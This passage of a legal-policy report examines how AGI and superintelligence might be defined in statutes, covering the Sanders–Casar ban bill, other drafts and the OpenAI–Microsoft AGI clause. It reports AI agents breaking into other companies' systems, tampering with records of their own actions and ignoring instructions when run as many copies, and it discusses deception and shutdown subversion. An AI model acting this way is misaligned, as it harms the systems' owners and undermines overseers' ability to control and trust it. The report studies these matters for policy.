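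The psychometric and skill-learning definitions did best, with three high grades and two partial ones each. OpenAI's Charter got a partial grade on all five. In the audit, Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI could benefit from either verdict, because declaring AGI can help it raise money and denying it can keep regulation away, and that the Charter doesn't assign anyone to certify AGI. ARC Prize is a public, nonprofit programme, but its staff control the tasks, and the dispute over setups shows how much that control can matter.

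Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family of definitions that equate AGI with superior task performance, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Levels of AGI placed the systems at its Emerging level. The claim failed under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence about jobs. A sixth position, skepticism that AGI should have a single definition, yielded no verdict.

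This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a claim that AI beats people at many tasks will satisfy a definition that requires only that. Aguilera Briones also assembled the task-performance definition from recurring phrases, so its four low grades apply to a text that no particular person defends. One person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the trial, and the paper acknowledges that independent graders might disagree. The useful finding is that people who accepted the same test results could still reach opposite verdicts.

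### The comparison on late-2026 models

That trial used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved about a quarter of the puzzles. The table repeats the comparison with newer results and adds the two DeepMind founders' definitions. A dash marks missing evidence, not a failing score.

| Definition | Verdict on 2024–2025 evidence | Late-2026 evidence | Verdict in December 2026 |
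|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many chosen tasks | Arrived, if the tasks are broad enough | GPT-6 Astra: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | Arrived, on the same condition |
| Levels of AGI: Competent | Not reached; systems were Emerging | — | Open |
| Ten human abilities, 100 points | Not reached; GPT-5 had 57 | — | Open |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a human | Not reached; 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2; 100% on ARC-AGI-3 adapted, 70.3% standard | Open; adapted test solved, other skills untested |
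| Most economically valuable work | Open | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; GDPval — | Open |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not assessed | Months-long search for weak points: — | Not reached, in Legg's view |
| Hassabis's full human range | Not assessed | Einstein Test: — | Not reached, in Hassabis's view |

The largest change is in skill learning, where systems that clearly failed in 2025 have now solved the successor test in one setup. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which bears directly on efficiency. The evidence in the task performance row already favoured the view that AGI has arrived, and better scores have strengthened it.

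The gap in the psychometric row would be the easiest to fill, because the tasks exist and anyone with access to a model can grade it. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 within a year was unlikely, mainly because of problems such as hallucination and the inability to keep learning. A developer might get around the memory problem with the kind of aid that helped on ARC-AGI-3. Graders would then have to decide whether to test the model alone or with its aids, and that choice could change the score as much as a new model would.

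Mathematics illustrates how much the definitions still differ at the top of the human range. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees recent AI work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as showing that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The team's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is expected in early 2027 and will instead measure the invention of new ideas. Hassabis's Einstein Test also requires invention, so proving a famous conjecture doesn't settle whether AI has met his standard, though it far exceeds what minimal AGI requires in mathematics.

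### Three different faults

People who complain that nobody can define AGI may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

One complaint is that the boundary is vague. Levels of AGI requires a certain performance on "most" tasks, and the Charter refers to "most" economically valuable work. Nobody has settled how to count tasks, so a system that can do about half of them is a borderline case.

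The term "AGI" has several meanings, so a system might clearly meet Chollet's definition and clearly fail OpenAI's. Aguilera Briones says the three leading definitions describe different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

The last complaint is that a system's abilities are uneven, so no single scale can rank every system. This would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on one definition and measured each ability perfectly. Neither the forgetful system with 90 points nor the steady one with 80 is better at everything, so which is closer to AGI depends on how much memory matters. Real systems are also uneven. The best can help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they still fail outright at some research tasks.

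A blurred boundary is not enough reason to keep AGI out of the law. Courts have applied terms such as "reasonable care" for generations without an exact definition. Most cases are clear, judges settle the rest by comparing them with earlier decisions, and people who don't want to be sued avoid borderline conduct. A legislature can also add a number, as the EU did when it attached a compute threshold to "high impact capabilities".

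The reply works less well for AGI than for negligence. Courts hear thousands of negligence cases, and each decision makes the standard a little clearer, but a field would enter the AGI phase only once. Courts also usually rule on negligence after the harm has happened, whereas a phase trigger has to work beforehand.

The reply doesn't address the other two faults. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care knows what the question is, but one deciding whether a model was AGI would first have to choose whether the term means learning new games, replacing workers or matching an educated adult. A statute can adopt one meaning, but a model's abilities would still reach human level at different times. A law that required human level in every ability wouldn't apply until the slowest one reached it, which might be musical judgement. If one ability were enough, pocket calculators would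 already have triggered the law, because they do arithmetic better than people. Any weighting in between is a political choice about which abilities matter, and the trigger date would depend on that choice as well as on the technology.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Some critics doubt that choosing a meaning would end the argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts in politics, art and morality, such as democracy, that competent speakers dispute without end. They disagree because applying the word also expresses approval, not because they are confused. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI shares several features of such concepts. Calling a machine intelligent is partly a value judgement, intelligence has many parts, and rival camps know that they disagree about what the word means. Gallie also required a shared example from which the dispute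 begins, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is a plausible candidate, since every definition in the table compares machines with people.

If this view is right, better systems should not end the disagreement, and 2026 was a fair test of that prediction. After GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI's Greg Brockman claimed that the model was AGI. Marcus (2026) answered in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but did not prove AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The two sides still disagreed after scores on a leading test had jumped from below 1% to nearly 100%.

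But the prediction would also have come true if "AGI" simply had several meanings. People who define AGI by paid work had no reason to change their minds over a set of games. To show that AGI is essentially contested, one would need to find people who still disagree after explaining what they mean, and much of the dispute seems to shrink at that point. With Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI, for example, two people can agree that a system is the first but not the second. Some of the confusion may also come from neglect. Psychologists have long had a statistical definition of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have largely argued without consulting it.

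The remaining dispute is over who gets to use the term "AGI", because money and regulation depend on it. A law would intensify that dispute. But the dispute comes from these stakes and doesn't show that the concept can't be settled. A legislature can define AGI for its own purposes without persuading everyone else to adopt its definition.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take the criticism further. They argue that a goal as contested as AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because the shared term creates an illusion of agreement. The definitions they collected are evidence of this illusion. Marcus's definition requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires AI to do every cognitive task better than the smartest humans, which others would call superintelligence.

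This is a strong argument against organising research around AGI, but it applies only partly to law. A government may think companies are foolish to pursue AGI and still need rules for what they build along the way. The warning about false agreement does apply, since legislators could pass a bill by a large majority because each understood AGI differently.

### Two forecasts with similar dates

Such an illusion can arise even between colleagues, as it does with Legg and Hassabis. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, which Kanchwala puts at roughly 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and by late November 2026 he had raised his provisional estimate to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Anyone who compared only the dates would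 conclude that the two men broadly agreed.

Hassabis and Legg are forecasting different systems. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human abilities, which is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Their dates for roughly the same kind of system are therefore about two to six years apart. Part of that difference is a disagreement about the pace of progress, which is hard to see when both use the word "AGI".

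Survey forecasts are also sensitive to wording. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two descriptions sound nearly alike. Both dates now look late, but failure to foresee recent progress doesn't explain the 69-year gap between them.

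If a law took effect two years before the expected arrival of AGI, its start date would depend on which definition and forecast it used. Under Legg's forecast for minimal AGI, the law would probably be in force already. Under Hassabis's forecast for AGI with the full human range of abilities, it would start in 2026 or 2027. Under Legg's forecast for nearly the same level of ability, it would start between 2029 and 2032.

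## Can AGI or superintelligence be defined well enough for a law?

A legislature can choose a meaning for "AGI" or "superintelligence", as it does for "vehicle" or "employee", without discovering what either really is. The definition is good if developers, regulators and judges can use it to identify the systems that lawmakers had in mind. Everyday usage is little help. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If a law used the word that way, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters.

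### What the wording has to do

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett lists the requirements for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive, catching cases that the rule's purpose doesn't call for, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it does. It should be precise enough that anyone who knows the facts can say whether a system falls under it, and understandable to the people who have to obey it. It should also be practicable, so that officials and companies can establish those facts without enormous effort, and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett concludes that no existing definition of "artificial intelligence" meets all these requirements. He advises lawmakers to stop using the term to set a law's scope and to name the risky designs, uses or capabilities instead.

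Definitions of AGI have different weaknesses. The one in OpenAI's Charter is flexible, because "most economically valuable work" will still have a meaning after the economy changes, but it isn't precise. The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues is much more precise but harder to apply, since a regulator would need access to the model and a team of graders. A safety rule that began at 100 points would also miss systems it should cover. A compute figure is precise and fairly easy to apply, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

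The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of how to define "frontier model" starts from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to stop novices from making pathogens should cover a narrow biology model, but a law meant to stop developers from losing control of their systems probably shouldn't. A single definition of "frontier model" would therefore serve at least one of these laws badly. The right definition of AGI also depends on the purpose of the law. A legislature worried about unemployment needs a definition based on work, while one worried about runaway systems needs a definition that includes autonomy.

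The drafters must also decide who writes the definition. A definition in a statute carries the legislature's authority but is slow to change, while an agency can revise its own rules more quickly. American drafters who prefer an agency now need to give it the power to define the term explicitly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, though they still respect a clear grant of that power. If a law mentioned superintelligence and left the rest to a new department without such a grant, judges could end up deciding what the word means.

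Congress can even let an agency complete the definition of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the Attorney General could temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, which made it a crime to manufacture or sell them. The law required him to consider certain factors first. Congress could use the same method for AI by describing the danger in a statute and having an agency maintain a list of the specific test results that trigger the law.

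### When the penalty is prison

How precise a legal definition must be depends on the consequences of misreading it. A developer unsure whether it must file a report can file one anyway and lose a few days of staff time, but a developer unsure whether its model is illegal must either abandon work that may be lawful or risk prosecution.

American constitutional law reflects this difference. A criminal statute is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can set the standard themselves. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped for loitering to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what qualified. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained why it tolerates vaguer rules for business. Companies can be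 expected to consult the law before they act, they can often ask the regulator what it means, and civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones. The Court added that a vague rule is easier to accept if it punishes only people who know they are breaking it.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem of AGI. A clause in a federal law lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then guess how dangerous that version was. The Court struck the clause down because it required this guesswork, but said it did not generally object to standards like "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to something a defendant actually did.

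A statute that punished people for building AGI would be easier to defend if it named tests and passing scores. Under a statute that punished people for coming near AGI, jurors would have to judge an imagined future, much as the clause in *Johnson* required judges to rate the risk of an imagined crime.

### Two ways to be superintelligent

The most ambitious attempt to write these terms into criminal law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with traits that might lead to it. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It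 doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first compares AI with people, and the sponsors have described it in several ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, covers a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of the same day from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors had apparently settled on the higher standard by the time they introduced the bill. Fortune describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability,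 and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

The difference between those verbs is roughly the difference between AGI and superintelligence. A machine that equalled people at everything but beat them at nothing would be AGI on the common definition. The summary would ban it, but the introduced bill would not. "A broad range" is also a lower bar than "most". A model that did two hundred kinds of office work as well as a clerk would cover a broad range of tasks, even if it couldn't do a thousand other kinds. Neither version specifies which humans to use for the comparison. Today's best models may already qualify if compared with a typical adult, but would not if compared with the leading specialist in every field.

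The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard. Without such a phrase, a developer could escape the ban by switching off one ability before an inspection and restoring it afterwards. But it is hard to decide which modifications count as easy. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 34 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a setup that preserved its reasoning. If adding a better memory to a model counts as an easy modification, a regulator has to judge each model by the best set of tools anyone could readily attach to it, including tools nobody has thought of yet. A drafter could limit this by defining "easily" with a number, such as a maximum cost set at a small percentage of the original training cost.

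The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It describes the danger well, but it is close to useless in court because a prosecutor could not safely demonstrate the ability. Whether a system has the ability also depends on its surroundings. The same model might be able to seize power in a country whose banks and power stations it already runs, but not in one where it only answers questions. The sponsors' summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" among the forms of disempowerment. Undermining is much weaker than overthrowing, and it might cover a program that ran a successful disinformation campaign.

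### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The most far-reaching part of the bill is its ban on precursors to superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, even if it is deployed only inside the company that built it.

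The list starts with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it also includes hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' announcement included "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities they wanted to outlaw.

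Read literally, "could lead to" excludes very little, since even fluent language or a longer memory could lead to superintelligence. The phrase sets no probability or time limit, and it leaves unclear whether a trait must be sufficient by itself or only one of many contributing factors. The phrase at issue in *Johnson*, "serious potential risk", at least implied some minimum. The vagueness matters little if the six traits are the whole definition, because a court can ignore the phrase and work from the list. But if the traits are only examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh after the fact.

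The one-page summary is milder and contains no ban on precursors. Under it, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and "supervise the removal" of those it found. A reader would expect a developer whose model turned out to be good at hacking to be ordered to fix it, but under the text Schlangen describes, the developer would already have broken the law. According to Stan, the longer section-by-section summary is similarly mild about self-modification, presenting it as something to monitor.

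A law would also have to specify what counts as each listed trait. A library can help a chemist make a weapon, so "weapons uplift" has to mean help beyond what people can get elsewhere, and someone must decide how much extra help counts and for whom. Deception might mean stating something false, pursuing a goal by causing a false belief, or hiding an ability from testers. A poker program that bluffs is deceptive in the second sense, though people don't consider it dangerous. Self-modification might cover only systems that retrain their own weights, or any agent that edits its own instructions and writes itself new tools.

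### A current model under the bill

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman thinks may qualify as AGI, on the day the sponsors announced their plan. The table applies the bill to the model, using evidence from other current systems where there is none for Astra.

| Condition | Evidence | Would it cover GPT-6 Astra? |
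|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (summary) | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench; Brockman's statement | Probably |
| Exceeds people in most domains or tasks (bill as introduced) | The same scores, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | Arguable either way |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity | No safe test exists | No evidence that it can |
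| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Anthropic's systems do 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision | Yes, if automating part of the process is enough |
| Hacks into computers | 100% on ExploitBench; OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Uplifts weapons design | The sponsors cite AI's use in creating new viruses | Depends on the baseline |
| Deceives humans | OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their actions | Probably |
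| Modifies its own functions | Agents can write code and tools for their own use | Depends on whether tools count |

Safeguards make the answers less certain. A public model may refuse to help with a weapon even though the knowledge is still in its weights. The first trait on the list refers to a "capacity", which suggests that a refusal is no defence. But a model that always refuses in public might be said not to "display" the trait. The first reading makes more sense for a safety law, because people regularly find ways around refusals. It also makes the ban wider, since a developer would have to remove the knowledge to comply, not just train the model to refuse.

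Even so, one clear "yes" is enough, since any single trait makes a system illegal. The two definitions of superintelligence would hardly matter for a model like this, because a prosecutor would not need to prove that it was smarter than people.

### Does the bill ban today's AI?

Schlangen says it does, citing the sponsors' own statement when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on their list. He concedes that "greatly accelerate" is open to dispute. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with the research, and people could disagree about whether a doubling is great. But he observes that "automate" has no such qualifier. He also objects that the criminal penalties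 apply to people who are merely reckless, meaning that they knew of a serious risk of breaking the law and went ahead.

His reading of the first trait is too hasty. Both verbs take "the process" of AI research and development as their object, and a system that does a quarter of the work has not obviously automated the process. Courts usually resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well hold that the trait requires AI to do nearly all of the work. A press release wouldn't change that, because courts give little weight to what sponsors tell reporters when it conflicts with the text. The hacking trait is harder to dispute. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems.

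The bill's structure gives a better reason to doubt that its sponsors meant to forbid so much. The pause applies to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure that triggers extra duties in the EU. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, and companies could then apply for a charter to build and sell advanced AI. If every leading model already displays a forbidden trait, a charter couldn't permit any of them, and the department would have few frontier systems to license. Judges try to avoid readings that leave much of a statute without effect. Casar also told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

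Somebody who wants frontier development to stop may be untroubled by all this and think a ban should reach today's models. Sanders said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. But then the law should say that it covers today's models, with a date and a list of models or a compute figure, so that Congress could vote on that. A legislator who read only the summary would think the bill halted new development for a time and outlawed a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. The ban on possession goes further, because it has no minimum size and could reach a graduate student who had downloaded an open model that hacks well.

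Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a ban that is permanent and that the United States would adopt alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, still wants one and could accept a pause that lasted for years. He wrote on the day of the announcement, three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, and some of his complaint only partly applies to the final version. The compute pause is temporary, and the bill would have the government seek agreements with other countries. But the bill's restrictions wouldn't depend on those agreements, and the ban on superintelligence has no end date, even if researchers learned how to control such a system. A law could address Marcus's objection to permanence by letting Congress or the department lift the ban once developers had proved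 a method of control.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, also declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a more measured approach was needed.

### The case for banning the steps before it

The sponsors have a serious reason to cover precursors, because a ban on superintelligence alone could be enforced only once somebody had built it. By then the system might be able to hide its capabilities, copy itself or resist being switched off. According to the one-page summary, the new agency would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but the summary doesn't explain how officials would destroy a system that, by the bill's second definition, could disempower humanity. If they couldn't, the law would have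 to stop developers earlier.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has made this argument in defence of the bill. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, reports him as saying that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act, and that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries take an expert to interpret. Scher and colleagues reason in the same way, but they say their draft treaty would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, whereas a ban on possessing any system with one listed trait includes no such commitment.

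Yampolskiy is right that the law can work with expert categories. Federal drug law treats a chemical "substantially similar" to a banned drug as if it were banned. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this standard was too vague, but held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew what he was dealing with, and sent the case back because the jury instructions had been wrong. Drug law also offers the best-developed example of regulating precursors. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is the main ingredient in one recipe for methamphetamine. American law lets pharmacies sell it in limited amounts to customers who show identification and sign a logbook. Possessing it is a serious crime if a person intends to make methamphetamine with it, or knows or has reason to believe that somebody will.

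Drug law intervenes before anyone has made methamphetamine. It imposes record-keeping and quantity limits on everybody, and reserves prison for people with a criminal purpose. The precursor ban in S. 5493 skips the records and limits, and treats the equivalent of a cold remedy as contraband, whatever its owner intends to do with it.

A defender can reply that chemists know how to make methamphetamine, but nobody knows how to make superintelligence. A regulator who doesn't know which step is last has some reason to stop all of them, and a mistake would do far more damage than a few more drug labs. This is a strong argument for caution about anything that plausibly brings superintelligence closer, and it would be a good argument for a wide ban if the listed traits were all steps toward it.

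Most of the capabilities the bill lists are not precursors to superintelligence, or at least not clearly. Automating AI research is one, because it lets one system produce a more capable one, and so is a system's ability to rewrite itself. (Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone.) But a narrow biology model that helps design weapons could make a pandemic more likely without bringing superintelligence any closer, and the reason to control it is the pandemic. Hacking is dangerous in itself and could also help a system escape. Deception matters mostly because it undermines the tests that every other rule relies on. By grouping all of these under "could lead to superintelligence", the bill makes some well-founded rules depend on a contested forecast. A defendant charged over a weapons-design model could argue that it would never have led to superintelligence,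 even though that should be irrelevant to the charge.

The sponsors say they are only holding companies to their word. Their announcement quotes Meta's statement that it would "stop development", OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", and a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause or delay new models. But the companies promised to stop only if a system became dangerous and they lacked adequate safeguards. The precursor ban keeps the first condition and drops the second, so a developer who contained a capable model perfectly would be as guilty as one who released it without safeguards. Restoring the second condition would bring the bill closer to those promises, but someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and the sponsors clearly don't trust the companies to do that.

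### Three drafts that ask less of the word

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is older and more cautious. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and developers who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. A system is "advanced" if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

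The bill also defines superintelligence, in words that the Sanders–Casar summary partly repeats, but a system must meet all three of its requirements. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. This would exclude a poker program that bluffs. It would also exclude a highly capable system that acts only when prompted, because the bill requires autonomy, which several respected definitions of AGI leave out.

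Little in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill depends on this definition. The duty to submit to testing, with its daily fines, depends on the compute figure. The definition applies when the department studies how close systems are to superintelligence and prepares options for Congress, up to nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. "Likely to arise" is a vague phase trigger, but it only leads civil servants to plan, and the only harm if they start too early is some unnecessary reports.

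Section 1535 of the defence law for 2026 has even less need for a precise definition. It has a Pentagon committee study systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and imposes nothing on private developers, so Congress could leave the term undefined. But later laws may reuse the committee's wording. In 2018 Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in a defence law, for the Pentagon's own purposes, and two years later it borrowed that definition for a law on the use of AI in civilian agencies. If the committee settles on a working definition of AGI, a future bill with penalties might copy it, and a jury could then have to apply a definition written to set the agenda of quarterly meetings.

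In Britain, the 2026 bill to ban superintelligent AI has drawn support on national security grounds. One supporter, in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called such AI "a force so uncontrollable" that developing it in the UK would endanger the country. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

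The speech focuses on control, while the American definitions focus on intelligence. This is an improvement by the Institute for Law & AI's standard, which begins with purpose. Casar also says that he wants to ban systems "too powerful to control", yet the first definition in his bill would outlaw a superhuman system even if it obeyed every instruction. But control is hard to use as a legal test, because the clearest evidence that a system is uncontrollable is that somebody has already lost control of it. A model may follow instructions for months in a chat window and then ignore them when it works among a thousand copies of itself, as OpenAI's agents did.

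The table gives grades for the tests in all four drafts. For the British bill, the grades are for uncontrollability, the idea the speech relies on, and a dash means that this idea alone doesn't determine the grade.

| Draft and test | Avoids catching too much | Avoids missing dangers | Precise | Practicable | Easy to update | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Partial | Permanent ban, prison |
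| Sanders–Casar: any one precursor | Low | High | Low | Partial | Partial | Permanent ban, prison |
| Hawley–Blumenthal: training compute | Partial | Partial | High | High | High | Testing, daily fines |
| Hawley–Blumenthal: superintelligence | High | Low | Low | Low | Partial | Government planning |
| Section 1535: AGI, undefined | Low | Partial | Low | High, for a study | High | Study and a report |
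| UK: uncontrollable AI | High | Partial | Low | Low | — | Ban |

Others might set some of these grades one step higher or lower. The precursor test gets a "partial" for practicability because a laboratory can test for hacking far more easily than for superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence gets a "low" for missing dangers because it would not cover a system that lacked any one of its elements, however harmful the system was. That flaw would be serious in a ban but is minor in a planning exercise.

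No test based on AGI or superintelligence gets a high grade for precision, and the only high grade goes to a number that measures neither. Congress has nevertheless enacted one of the terms, in section 1535. The grades suggest a way for Sanders and Casar to redraft their bill. The statute could keep the prevention of superintelligence as the purpose of the department's rules. The department would publish the tests and passing scores for each trait, as the Attorney General lists drugs, and developers would have to report any system that passed a test. People would face prison only if they knew a system had reached a published score and continued without permission, or if they hid the results.

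## What happened when agreements and rules depended on a declared stage?

No court or regulator has yet had to apply a statutory definition of AGI or superintelligence to a real system. The closest test is a private contract. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI over those years, so both companies had good reason to care whether it had.

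### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become an ordinary product company. That July it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Investors could profit from technology developed on the way to AGI, but AGI itself would stay with the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

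In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that the new system would from then on fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said it was unusual for a board to decide something so technical but saw no legal obstacle. He was more worried about Microsoft, a very large investor whose interests might directly conflict with the nonprofit's. By contrast, he said, the Hershey Trust, a nonprofit that also controls a business, has no minority shareholder to object to its decisions. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, cited one safeguard against such conflicts: most of the directors owned no equity in OpenAI.

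Within days, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned in less than a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't over AGI, but it tested the board's independence. A board that could not enforce its dismissal of the chief executive would have struggled to tell its largest investor that the licence had ended.

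The contract also contained a test for AGI that outsiders didn't know about. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

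This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term because it prevented OpenAI from using the word "AGI" to get out of the deal before its investors had been paid. The two companies would still have had to judge whether a system was able to generate $100 billion, a forecast they could have argued about for years. The public accounts of the contract are also hard to reconcile. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, yet the contract reportedly had a clause that denied Microsoft access to AGI.

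OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) outlined, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. If the panel agreed, the companies' revenue-share agreement would end. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would last only until AGI.

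In the published outline, the panel verified declarations that OpenAI made, and neither the panel nor Microsoft could start the process. The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could not have made OpenAI declare it on time, or at all. The deal also reversed the clause's original purpose by giving Microsoft rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

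Nobody outside the companies could judge how the panel would have worked. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that they had not announced its members, its criteria or even a definition of AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, showed that they had no shared definition or timeline. Two months before the deal, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

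On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still stood. OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Both were dropped two months later. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

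| Terms | Who would decide | Test | What would end at AGI | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
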